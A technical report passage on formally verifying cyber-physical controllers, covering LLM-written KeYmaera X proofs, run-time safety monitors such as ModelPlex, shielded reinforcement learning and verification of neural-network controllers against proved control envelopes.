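The core of KeYmaera X represents an unfinished proof as a conclusion with a list of open goals, as *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X* (2021) describes. A proof step can replace a goal only with goals that together imply it. The conclusion becomes a theorem when the list is empty.

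Suppose the model proposes e − p > 0 as the loop invariant for the train from the first section. KeYmaera X accepts any formula as a proposed invariant, but it adds the goal of proving that one round of the loop preserves it. The first section showed that this goal is false, so no sequence of valid steps can prove it, and the model has to try another invariant. The model also cannot switch to an easier theorem, because the pipeline supplies the theorem and the model writes only the tactic.

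Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, makes the same argument for software. He argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. A mistake in the pipeline's prompt illustrates this. The manual describes the rule for proving "A or B" as leaving both to be proved, although proving either one is enough. This mistake can only make the model waste some attempts. Human experts need a checker too. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) reports that many of its proof techniques had earlier versions that turned out to be unsound.

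This protection does not extend to the arithmetic, which KeYmaera X leaves to outside solvers. One of GPT-5's tactics, for the predator–prey problem below, explicitly calls the solver Z3 14 times. A search that keeps trying proofs until one passes has more chances to hit a solver bug than a person who writes one careful proof. Mitsch and colleagues say a verified replacement for these solvers is under development. *HHLPy* (2022), the paper on the prover of that name, notes that the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq can independently check KeYmaera X proofs.

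### Predators and prey at equilibrium

Kabra and colleagues explain one of their five problems in detail. A forest department must keep a prey population x and a predator population y above the minimum numbers x_min and y_min. It can release any number of extra animals but cannot remove any. The environment decides how much time passes between releases and how many rounds there are. Meanwhile, the populations follow the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard model of predators and prey:

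```
x′ = a·x − b·x·y
y′ = d·x·y − g·y
```

Prey multiply at rate a, and predators die at rate g. The other two terms describe encounters between the species, which reduce the prey and feed the predators.

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.03, d = 0.001 and g = 0.4, and the department must keep at least 300 prey and 10 predators. It now has 350 and 12, which meets both limits. But if it does nothing, the prey will multiply, the predators will multiply after them, and the prey will then fall to about 208. Such a cycle is hard to follow numerically over long periods. The aim for a related problem in ARCH-COMP 2025 was to cover 3.64 units of time, whereas the department must stay within its limits indefinitely.

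The solution is to stop the population cycle. The prey's rate of change is x(a − b·y), which is zero when y = a/b, here 20. The predators' rate of change is y(d·x − g), which is zero when x = g/d, here 400. If the department releases 50 prey and 8 predators to reach these levels, both populations stay constant however long the wait between rounds, so it releases nothing in later rounds.

To turn this idea into a proof, the model had to find a loop invariant:

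x_min ≤ x ≤ g/d and y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b, where a, b, d and g are positive.

The upper limits are necessary because the department cannot remove animals. If there were 450 prey, it could not get down to 400. The model also had to find two values, because a proof that a suitable release exists has to name one. It chose

g/d − x for the prey and a/b − y for the predators.

The upper limits in the invariant ensure that neither value is negative, so the department is allowed to make both releases.

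The proof must also show that the populations stay at equilibrium. The differential invariant rule from the first section does not apply directly, because it needs the rates of change to be zero without assuming that x = g/d and y = a/b, and they are zero only under that assumption. GPT-5 used a less common rule, for *differential radical invariants*, which allows the assumption but may require the proof to check higher derivatives. Checking only the first derivative can lead to mistakes. For example, if x′ = 1, the rate of change of x² is 2x, which is zero when x = 0, but x² = 0 does not stay true because the second derivative is 2. The check succeeds for the populations, and the finished tactic has 49 lines.

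The proof holds for all positive values of a, b, d and g for which the equilibrium lies above the minimum numbers. The policy would be fragile in a real forest, however, because it requires exact counts and rates. With 401 prey and 20 predators, the populations would move in a tiny cycle around the equilibrium and stay far above the minimum without any releases, yet the invariant excludes this state. The proof avoids the nonlinear motion by keeping the system at equilibrium, so it gives little evidence of how well GPT-5 could reason about the cycle.

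### Results on five proofs

Kabra and colleagues gave each problem two sets of four parallel runs. A set ended when one run found a proof or when model use across the four runs had cost $12, so the limit for each problem was $24. The table shows both sets.

| Problem | Task | Cost ($) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant | absorb enough heat by a deadline with a limited amount of coolant | 6.9 and 5.8 | 47 and 40 |
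| Train | stop before e, with air brakes and speed-dependent resistance | 7.0 and 5.2 | 44 and 31 |
| Predator–prey | keep both populations above a minimum | 12.0 and 3.6 | 93 and 28 |
| Chemical reaction | stay below a maximum temperature | 2.0 and 3.7 | 17 and 32 |
| Van der Pol | keep the sum of two oscillators' positions below a limit | 3.3 and 5.5 | 27 and 41 |

The pipeline proved all five problems, and only the first set of runs on the predator–prey problem failed to produce a proof. KeYmaera X's existing automation proved none. When the model received the full history of attempts instead of summaries, it proved only two, the chemical reaction and the Van der Pol oscillators. Using summaries changed the cost of proving the chemical reaction little, from about $5 to $6, but reduced the cost for the oscillators from about $15 to $9. The first set of runs on the coolant problem took 47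 minutes, compared with three days for the human expert.

The chemical reaction took the fewest resources to prove safe. Two substances, A and B, react and heat the reactor. The environment switches the reaction on and off, so the only protection is to limit the material put in. Each unit of A that reacts raises the temperature by the same amount. If the reactor is at 300 degrees, contains 20 units of A and heats up by 5 degrees per unit, it cannot exceed 400 degrees. The temperature plus 5 times the remaining amount of A is a differential invariant, meaning that it stays constant whether the reaction is on or off.

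The Van der Pol problem concerns two coupled oscillators with nonlinear damping. The controller sets their positions and velocities once, and the sum of the positions must then stay below a positive limit forever. The motion can be complicated, but if the oscillators start with opposite positions and velocities, these remain opposite and the positions always sum to zero. Setting all four values to zero is even simpler, because then nothing moves.

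For the train, the extra physics does not make the basic safety argument harder, because resistance and air brakes only slow the train further. A train that could stop with its normal brakes alone can still stop. The problem therefore assumes a distance of more than v²/(2B), as in the first section. The nested loop for the air brakes complicates the structure of the proof. The freight controller that Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer designed by hand had a harder task, because it used these forces to stop close to the limit without passing it.

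GPT-5 can find an equilibrium or a conserved quantity and turn it into a formal proof. The older automation could not do either on these problems. Many robot problems may have no such shortcut. For example, an arm that moves among obstacles has to keep moving, and its safe set may have no short description.

### Writing the control conditions

In the proof experiments, people supplied the system's starting conditions. Synthesis is harder because the pipeline must find both these conditions and the controller's rules. The user provides a hybrid game and a plain-language description of the desired solution. For the predator–prey problem, the request was to bring the populations to equilibrium as soon as possible. The output is a subvalue map, which gives a formula for each point in the game (see the section on robust control).

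The language model first writes a strategy in words. The pipeline then works backwards through the game, like the 2025 tool. It calculates the easy formulas itself and uses the model to guess the ones for loops, motion and open choices. Z3 or KeYmaera X's ordinary automation then checks each guess.

A check can fail because the guess is right but too difficult for the automation, in which case the proof pipeline can try to prove it. It can also fail because the guess is wrong, perhaps due to a mistake several steps earlier. For example, a loop invariant that is too weak can make it impossible to find correct formulas inside the loop. The language model estimates which explanation is more likely. If a mistake is more likely, the model also selects which earlier guess to change, and the pipeline continues from there.

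Kabra and colleagues allowed four runs and a total of $10 per problem. The full pipeline solved four of the five problems, whereas their 2025 synthesis tool had solved none. Without the two recovery options, the pipeline could only repeat its guesses in a fixed order, and it solved two problems, the chemical reaction and the oscillators.

The paper does not name the problem that the full pipeline failed to solve, but judging by the costs, it was probably the coolant system, which used the entire $10 budget while the others cost between $0.70 and $5.50. Its long starting condition has to distinguish systems that have already absorbed enough heat from those that still can, and for the latter compare the heat still to be absorbed with the remaining time and coolant. How much heat a unit of coolant absorbs depends on a temperature difference that changes as the system runs. GPT-5 could prove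 this condition sufficient when people supplied it, but apparently could not find it within the budget.

The formal checks establish that a controller following the map never loses and never gets stuck, but not that the solution matches the user's request. In another experiment, Kabra and colleagues removed the initial analysis and planning. The pipeline then returned three verified maps, but one of them was not the solution the user had asked for. A proof cannot detect this kind of error because the request is not part of the formula, so someone has to read the map.

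A map can also match the request and still be of little use to a learned controller. The map in the predator–prey example allows exactly one release in each state, such as 50 prey and 8 predators when there are 350 prey and 12 predators, so a learned controller has nothing to choose. CESAR searches for the most permissive envelope, whereas the new pipeline follows the user's description, so a request for a single strategy may produce a very narrow envelope.

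### How much five problems can show

The results show that a language model can write proofs of this kind, but they are weak evidence of how often it will succeed. Kabra and colleagues designed the five problems themselves and counted a problem as solved if any of several runs succeeded. Even if the problems were a random sample, a method with a true success rate of 55% would prove all five about one time in twenty.

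None of the five systems is a robot, though the train comes closest, moving along a line. Their models also have far fewer changing quantities than a seven-joint arm. The ARCH-COMP case studies would be a useful next test, since they include two problems about robot collision avoidance and three of the eight still need scripts. Mitsch and colleagues hope that language models can replace such scripts, which work for only one problem each, with general automation. Mitsch also helped create the pipeline. However, the case studies that need scripts involve harder arithmetic, and a language model can help with this only by choosing steps that leave easier formulas for the solver.

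All the runs used GPT-5, and there seem to be no published results from this pipeline with a stronger model. Progress elsewhere suggests that the figures are already out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. Lean has a large library and many users, so this success may not carry over fully to KeYmaera X's tactic language, which is much less widely used. But current models can make use of far more than a $24 budget and a few dozen attempts.

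### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Language models have written proofs on a much larger scale for ordinary software. Large software proofs used to take years. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

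The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Each statement covers every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a test tries. Claude then proved the statements about the compiled machine code. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. The proof attempts also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

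The guarantee is limited to 239 entry points into the libraries, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that a program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, but a library that returns a wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

Given these results, writing proofs will probably soon stop being the main obstacle for hybrid systems too. Working out what to prove is harder. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck shifts to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. For the 123 libraries, much of this work was already done. The fuzz tests defined what to check, "does not crash" means nearly the same for every program, and a processor's manual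 defines what each instruction does. In a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to a published standard. No such standard describes how a robot's gripper slides on a wet cup or how far its brakes fade when hot. Before a language model can prove anything about the robot, an engineer has to measure these things, express them as differential equations and ranges of disturbance, and decide which states count as unsafe.

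## Monitoring a learned controller at run time

A control envelope can make a learned controller safe without any proof about the controller. While the robot operates, the learned controller proposes an action, and a small program called a *run-time monitor* evaluates the guard for that action. If the guard is true, the robot carries out the proposed action. If it is false, the robot carries out a fallback action that has its own safety proof, such as braking. From the controller, the monitor needs only the proposed action, so it works for a network of any size and stays the same when engineers retrain the network.

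### One control cycle of a train

Suppose a neural network drives the train from the earlier sections, which accelerates at 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision every two seconds. It is travelling at 20 m/s, 300 metres before e. One control cycle has five steps:

1. The sensors measure the train's position and speed.
2. The monitor compares them with the previous measurements to check that the train has moved as the model predicts.
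3. The network proposes an action, in this case to accelerate.
4. The monitor evaluates the guard. At 20 m/s the guard requires more than 261.5 metres, so it accepts the proposal.
5. The train accelerates until the next cycle.

Two seconds later, the train is moving at 21 m/s and has 259 metres left. The network again proposes to accelerate, but the guard now requires 285 metres, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the train brakes. Stopping from 21 m/s takes 220.5 metres, which would leave 38.5 metres. If the network keeps proposing to accelerate, the train brakes for five cycles. It is then moving at 11 m/s with 99 metres left. The guard requires only 95 metres at that speed, so the monitor accepts the next proposal to accelerate.

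Engineers have used similar arrangements, called Simplex, since the 1990s, in which a trusted controller takes over from an untrusted one. According to Platzer, the monitors described below go further because they come with a proof of correctness and check the physics as well as the control decisions.

### From a hybrid program to an executable check

The monitor must detect the first departure from the proved model, while the proof still guarantees that a safe action exists. Checking only the safety requirement, which for the train is e − p > 0, would be too late, because the train has already passed e when that check fails.

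Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, generate such a monitor from the hybrid program. The monitor has to decide whether the model could have produced the latest measurements. Let p and v be the earlier position and speed, and p⁺ and v⁺ the later ones. If α* is the model with its loop, the question in dL is whether

`⟨α*⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ …)`

is true, meaning that at least one run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones.

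A robot cannot evaluate this formula directly, since it contains a loop, open choices and a differential equation. ModelPlex therefore uses the theorem prover to simplify it before the robot starts:

- The loop becomes a single round, because the monitor runs again after every round.
- A choice between two programs becomes "or", and a test becomes a condition joined by "and".
- The differential equation becomes its solution, with an unknown duration.
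- The unknown values disappear, because the later measurements supply them. The duration, for example, is the timer reading t⁺.

For the train, these steps give the following formula, where G is the guard on acceleration:

```
( (a⁺ = A ∧ G)  ∨  a⁺ = −B )
∧  v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺
∧  p⁺ = p + v·t⁺ + a⁺·t⁺²/2
∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
```

The prover shows that whenever this formula is true, the model has a matching run. It cannot prove the formula itself in advance, because whether the formula is true depends on what the train does. If the formula is true for the current cycle's measurements, the proof for that cycle is complete. Some simplification steps may make the formula stricter than necessary, which can cause false alarms but never a false approval.

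The formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand. Mitsch and Platzer warn that it is tempting to turn the assignment `t := 0` into the condition t⁺ = 0, which is wrong because the timer has been running since the assignment. Another easy mistake is to check the domain of the motion only at the end and not at the beginning.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the first state meets the model's starting condition and the monitor accepts every pair of consecutive measurements, then the model could have produced the whole sequence of measured states. The safety proof covers all such sequences, so every measured state is safe.

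Evaluating the formula takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer use interval arithmetic to rule out rounding errors, and this makes the monitor slightly stricter. They applied the method to five models, including the European Train Control System and a ground robot that avoids collisions. A later section covers *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018), which extends the proof to the compiled program.

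### Checking the action and checking the motion

The *controller monitor* checks whether the model allows the proposed action before the command reaches the motors. For the train, this check is essentially the first line of the formula. One cycle later, the *model monitor* uses the whole formula to check whether the machine also moved as the equations predict.

A rejected action is easy to handle, because the fallback action is proved safe. A mismatch detected by the model monitor is more serious, because the proof for the fallback action relies on the same equations that the measurements contradict. For example, the train from the section on robust control starts to brake from 20 m/s with 230 metres left, but its brakes deliver only 80% of their nominal strength. After two seconds the equations predict a speed of 18 m/s, and the sensors measure 18.4. Both monitors work correctly, and the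 model monitor detects the mismatch immediately, but the train can no longer stop before e.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a *prediction monitor*, which checks before the robot acts that the proposed action keeps the system within the loop invariant until the next cycle, even if the motion deviates from the equations by up to a stated amount. Without this limit, no monitor could guarantee safety, because the robot might do anything between two measurements. The monitor covers only the next cycle, so a lasting fault such as worn brakes should be part of the model from the start.

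Clocks drift and sensors are imprecise, so measured speeds almost never satisfy v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺ exactly. According to Mitsch and Platzer, monitors for exact models are safe but tend to switch to the fallback action rather often. They therefore include the expected errors in the model. In their water tank example, the measured level may differ from the true level by a fixed amount, the flow may vary, and the clock may run slow. The monitor then checks whether *some* error within these limits explains the measurements. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops this approach for systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

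If the train's model allows for brakes between 80% and 100% of nominal strength, a measured speed of 18.4 m/s no longer raises an alarm, but the guard on acceleration becomes stricter, as it did in the section on robust control. The engineer therefore has to choose between a narrow model that causes frequent alarms and a wide one that makes the guards stricter.

### Learning inside the guard

A monitor can also protect the robot during training, when a reinforcement learning algorithm tries actions whose effects it hasn't yet learned. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) call this *justified speculative control* and present it as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning. In each cycle, the controller monitor removes the actions not proved safe, and the learning algorithm chooses among the rest, using the reward to learn which is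 best.

When the model monitor fails, ModelPlex switches to the fallback action, whereas this method lets the learner choose any action until the motion matches the model again. The argument is that the list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so the learner is justified in trying actions outside that list. Whether this is wise depends on the fault. If the train's brakes are weak, full braking is still its best option, and anything else would make the overrun worse. But if the fallback action itself caused the problem, for example because hard braking makes a car skid, continuing it would be a mistake.

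Fulton and Platzer prove that every state reached during learning is safe if the model has a safety proof and describes the environment accurately. The model is accurate if, whenever the learner takes an allowed action, the resulting state is one the model allows. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm because it depends only on which actions the algorithm may choose from. It also extends to the policy that training produces, if a known safe fallback policy is available.

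The method's pseudocode assumes that at least one action is always allowed. The theorem avoids this assumption by letting the learning process end when no allowed action is left, but a moving car would still need a safe action at that point. CESAR's envelopes guarantee that an allowed action always exists in the model, but a handwritten envelope needs a separate proof of this.

### Cars that never crash but fall behind

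Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise control system that follows another car. The model uses the distance and relative speed between the two cars. The controller can increase the relative speed, decrease it or keep it the same. Increasing it is always allowed and helps to open the gap. Decreasing it is allowed only when the cars are far enough apart, and keeping it the same is allowed only when it is zero. The learner used Q-learning with a table that stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state.

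After training, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those where even full braking would not prevent a crash. The table shows how many starts led to a crash, to losing the car ahead, or to steady following.

| Training steps | Learner | Crash | Falls behind | Steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | monitored | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | unmonitored | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
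| 10,000 | monitored | 0 | 12,538 | 310 |
| 10,000 | unmonitored | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | unmonitored | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The monitored learner never crashed, as the theorem predicts, and it followed steadily from more starts than the unmonitored one. But even after 100,000 steps, it fell behind the car ahead from 96% of the starts. Fulton and Platzer write that monitoring led to fewer cases of falling behind, but their figures show over five times as many as without it. A safety proof does not establish that the car does its job, and a car that always drops back would satisfy this one.

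The results do not show how much of this poor performance comes from the guards. The unmonitored learner crashed from 82% of the starts and hardly improved with a hundred times more training, so the learning algorithm itself was probably weak. A better learner might make much better use of the actions the guards allow.

In a second experiment, the simulator shifted the relative position of the cars by two units with a probability of 5%, which violates the theorem's assumption. After the three lengths of training, the monitored policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 starts, and the unmonitored ones from more than 10,500 each time. In a variant, the learner received a reward for returning to states that the model describes well. This reduced the number of crashing starts from 41 to 34 when the probability of a shift was 50%, and from 3 to 2 when it was 5%, though the second reduction could easily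 be chance.

These disturbances were brief, and the model was correct again afterwards. If the model is permanently wrong, the learner needs a different one. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton et al., 2019) addresses this case, which a later section covers.

### Teaching the learner to avoid interventions

If a monitor blocks unsafe actions during training, the controller never encounters the crashes those actions would have caused, so it may not learn to stop proposing them. Qian and Mitsch point out in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that such blocking can make the controller less safe in operation unless it also learns how to return to safe states.

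Interventions can also interfere with learning. Suppose the network proposes to accelerate, the monitor makes the train brake instead, and the training data record the result as the outcome of accelerating. The network then learns that accelerating near e slows the train down. The training data should therefore contain the action that the robot actually carried out. Even with correct data, the network will not learn to avoid proposing forbidden actions if rejected proposals carry no penalty.

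Qian and Mitsch turn the monitor into part of the reward. An ordinary monitor only returns true or false, so a learner cannot tell a near miss from a large violation. They convert the monitor's formula into a number that is positive when the action is allowed and negative when it is forbidden. An inequality θ ≥ 0 gets the value θ, "and" becomes the smaller of two values, and "or" becomes the larger. At 20 m/s, the inequality in the train's acceleration guard has the value 38.5 with 300 metres left and −31.5 with 230 metres left.

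An equation that holds has the value zero, so taking the smaller value would hide how well the other conditions are satisfied. The conversion therefore skips equations that hold and gives each one that doesn't a penalty equal to the size of its error.

The simplest version of the reward adds the number only when it is negative, because a learner that was also rewarded for a larger safety margin might stay far from every limit and make no progress. The formula also mixes metres, metres per second and metres per second squared, so the smallest number may not belong to the most important condition. Qian and Mitsch therefore rescale the values of individual conditions without changing their signs. In one example, exceeding a speed limit by 2 units counts as −8, and exceeding it by an eighth of a unit counts as −0.5.

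A third version, potential-based reward shaping, rewards the *change* in the safety value from one step to the next. It guarantees that the policy with the highest original reward stays the best one. This helps if the original reward already describes the task well, but if the best policy is unsafe, the added term cannot make a safe one optimal instead.

### Faster training without a guarantee

The experiments used a simulated vehicle that was meant to drive as fast as possible within speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and again 50 km/h. Qian and Mitsch derived the monitor from the train controller that Platzer and Quesel verified in 2009. For comparison, they trained an agent with a hand-written speeding penalty.

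| Reward for safety | Speed limit applies | Epochs until training settled | Reward at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten penalty | as posted | 3,000 | −200 |
| monitor value | from the start of the zone | 1,250 | −300 |
| monitor value | by the end of the zone | 1,750 | −325 |
| monitor value, rescaled | by the end of the zone | 3,000 | −310 |
| change in monitor value | by the end of the zone | 2,250 | −300 |

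The rewards in the last column are not directly comparable because they come from different formulas. When Qian and Mitsch scored all the agents with the original formula, the handwritten penalty gave the best result. The other agents kept a larger distance from the speed limit, which is safer but slower. The training times are not directly comparable either, because the agent with the handwritten penalty had a learning rate ten times higher than the others.

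In the last three rows, the researchers deliberately gave the monitor an unusual rule that required the vehicle to meet a limit only by the end of its zone. The agent with the rescaled reward showed this behaviour most clearly. It was still driving so fast at the end of the 80 km/h zone that it violated the monitor's condition on entering the 40 km/h zone. Some agents trained with the normal rule also drove too fast when the next limit was lower than the current one.

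Shaping the reward can therefore make violations rarer, but it cannot rule them out. Qian and Mitsch suggest combining reward shaping with a monitor that blocks unsafe actions. They did not test the combination, so their results do not show how many interventions the shaped reward would prevent.

### Shields computed from finite models

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning calls a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions a *shield*. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) groups shielding with justified speculative control as methods that maximise a reward while exploring safely. The two differ mainly in the model they use. Shields usually come from a finite *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of every next state for each state and action.

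Unlike the hybrid programs in this report, a finite model can represent chance, such as a robot slipping on one step in ten. The shield then has to keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit, which may be more practical than ruling out every conceivable slip. However, a robot's position and speed are continuous, so someone has to divide them into cells, and the number of cells grows as described in the section on numerically computed safe sets. Brorholt et al. (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, consider the exact problem intractable for nonlinear hybrid systems and compute shields from an approximate finite representation instead. A dL guard avoids the division into cells but requires equations that the prover can handle.

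### Shields for unknown probabilities

Most shields assume that the relevant probabilities are known. In practice, engineers estimate them from data, and an estimate can be too optimistic. If a robot takes an action ten times without an accident, the estimated accident probability is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval extends up to 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the upper limit falls below 0.4%.

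*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from these intervals. An imagined adversary picks the worst probabilities within them, as in a hybrid game. The shield keeps a *violation budget*, the maximum probability with which the robot may still break the safety rule. It permits a choice only if, under the worst probabilities, the expected budget needed afterwards is no larger than the current budget.

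Suppose the remaining budget is 5%. A shortcut leads to a slippery area with a probability between 10% and 20%, and even the best policy breaks the rule in 30% of cases there. Everywhere else the robot can stay safe. In the worst case the risk of the shortcut is 20% × 30% = 6%, so the shield does not let the robot take it every time. A shield that used the midpoint of 15% would calculate 4.5% and permit the shortcut, although the true risk might be above the limit. The robust shield allows the robot to choose at random between the shortcut and a safe detour. If it takes the shortcut half the time, the worst-case risk is 3%.

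Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits respects the limit. Under further conditions, the shield also permits a policy that earns nearly as much reward as the best safe policy. This corresponds to CESAR's aim of finding the most permissive envelope. When the system's probabilities are unknown, the probability of a violation stays below the limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities. The confidence that they do was 95% in the experiments.

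The experiments covered two variants each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pacman. The researchers drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for every action in every state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built, and their reward approached that of a shield built with perfect knowledge as the number of samples grew. Shields based on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety level with small and medium samples. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no robust shield could meet the safety level.

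The proofs are stronger evidence for safety than these measurements, which used 15 episodes per evaluation. A policy that breaks the rule in 5% of episodes would complete 15 episodes without a violation almost half the time. The method also must sample every safety-relevant action, including the dangerous ones, so the data must come from earlier accidents or a simulator. With a simulator, the 95% confidence applies to the simulator's probabilities, and a real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one. None of the three tasks involves a robot with continuous motion.

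### Requiring the robot to get somewhere in time

The shields described so far prevent bad events but do not make the robot complete a task. *Signal temporal logic* can also express tasks with deadlines, such as "visit a charger at least once in every 90 time steps". In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) enforce such tasks throughout training, so that a drone, for example, does not run out of power while it is learning.

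Their method corrects the learner's proposed actions instead of rejecting them. It calculates the robot's spare time, which is the time left until the deadline minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a charger is 30 metres away and can move at 0.5 m/s, and the deadline is in 40 seconds. The charger could be 50 metres away by then. If the robot can travel at 2 m/s and wind can slow it by 0.5 m/s, the trip takes up to 33 seconds, which leaves about 7 seconds to spare. While there is plenty of spare time, the method leaves the learner's actions unchanged. As the spare time runs out, it adds the smallest correction that still gets the robot to the charger in time. The training data record the corrected action.

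Yüksel and colleagues tested two tasks in simulation, with 300 time steps per episode and ten training runs each. The robot earned its reward by monitoring a fixed area. In the first task, it also had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it succeeded in 99.56% of cases during training. In the second, it had to reach two randomly moving targets within set times, stay at each for ten steps and visit a moving charger at least every 110 steps. It succeeded in 95.2% of cases. Robots with these tasks earned less than an unconstrained robot, and those with the second task earned the least, because they spent more time away from the monitored area.

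The failures occur because the robot has a top speed. When no permitted speed is fast enough to meet a deadline, the method relaxes the requirement as little as possible, and the robot usually arrives slightly late. Yüksel and colleagues prove a bound on this delay. Arriving late at a charger is often acceptable, but relaxing a requirement to stay clear of a wall could cause a collision.

The calculation also assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction and that the limits on its speed, the wind and the targets are known. A car has to turn first, and a heavy arm takes time to accelerate. The researchers suggest adding turning time to the estimated trip time, but leave the full analysis of such machines to future work.

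## Proving that a neural network takes only permitted actions

A run-time monitor makes an unreliable network safe by overriding its actions, but each intervention may disrupt the robot's task. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the trained network never chooses an action outside the control envelope. The robot would then no longer need the check on the network's actions, but it would still need the check on its motion, because the proof relies on the same differential equations to describe that motion. The proof covers only one fixed set of network weights, so engineers have to verify the network again after any further training.

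### From a safety proof to a question about the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduced a method of this kind called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope with a finished dL proof and takes two formulas from it. One is the loop invariant, and the other is the controller monitor that ModelPlex generates. Together they give a question about the network alone:

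Is there a state satisfying the loop invariant in which the network's output violates the monitor formula?

If the answer is no, the envelope permits every action the network takes from a state in the invariant. The dL proof shows that permitted actions keep the system in the invariant, so the next decision starts there too, and the system stays safe for unlimited time. The question contains no loop or differential equation, because the dL proof has already dealt with both.

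Suppose a network drives the train from the earlier sections and has learned to accelerate exactly when the distance to e is more than 14 times the speed. At 20 m/s it accelerates only above 280 metres, which is stricter than necessary because the guard requires 261.5. At 22 m/s it accelerates above 308 metres, but the guard requires 309.5. A verifier could return a train at 22 m/s with 309 metres left as a counterexample. After two seconds of acceleration, the train would be moving at 23 m/s and need 264.5 metres to stop, but have only 264. The rule also fails near standstill, where it allows a train to set off one metre short of e. Tests at ordinary speeds would miss both faults.

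To turn this argument into a theorem, Teuber and colleagues define a hybrid program that computes the same output as the network. They prove that if a sound verifier finds no violation, the dL safety statement remains valid when this program replaces the envelope. The theorem covers networks with most of the usual activation functions, the nonlinear functions that each neuron applies to its input.

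Passing the check guarantees safety, but a network can fail it and still never cause an accident. The violation may be in a state the network never reaches, or the envelope may forbid a harmless action. CESAR's search for the most permissive envelope also helps here, since a needlessly strict guard would make safe networks fail.

### Curved guards and piecewise linear networks

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the train's guard contains the square of the speed. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm called Mosaic and implemented it in a tool, N³V, for networks with *ReLU* neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same neurons have positive inputs, the network is a linear function, so the state space divides into many flat-sided regions with one linear function in each.

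Mosaic first encloses every curve between straight line segments. Between 20 and 22 m/s, for example, the train's guard rises from 261.5 to 309.5 metres. A straight line between these points runs at most half a metre above the true curve. An ordinary verifier can check the network against the line, and a network that accelerates only above the line is safe at these speeds.

The approximation can cause false alarms. At 21 m/s the guard requires 285 metres and the line 285.5, so a network that accelerates with 285.2 metres left appears to violate the condition. For each apparent violation, Mosaic finds the region in which it occurred, replaces the network with the linear function for that region, and uses an SMT solver to check the original curved condition. This check has one variable per network input, usually two or three in these examples, regardless of the number of neurons. This step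 makes the method complete as well as sound, meaning that it reports a violation exactly when there is one.

Monitor formulas also contain many cases joined by "and" and "or". Splitting such a formula into every combination of these cases would have produced up to 39 trillion queries for one of the aircraft networks below. Mosaic divides the input space into non-overlapping regions and collects all the forbidden outputs for each region in one query, which reduced the number of queries to about 19,000. In the worst case, the running time can still double with each additional neuron.

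### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

In the first case study, a car follows another car travelling at constant speed. The follower's network has four layers of 64 neurons. N³V took 87 seconds to find that the network chose a forbidden action in about 3% of the state space, and a simulation from one of these regions ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues also gave the complete question to six general-purpose solvers, including Z3 and Mathematica, and none answered it within 12 hours.

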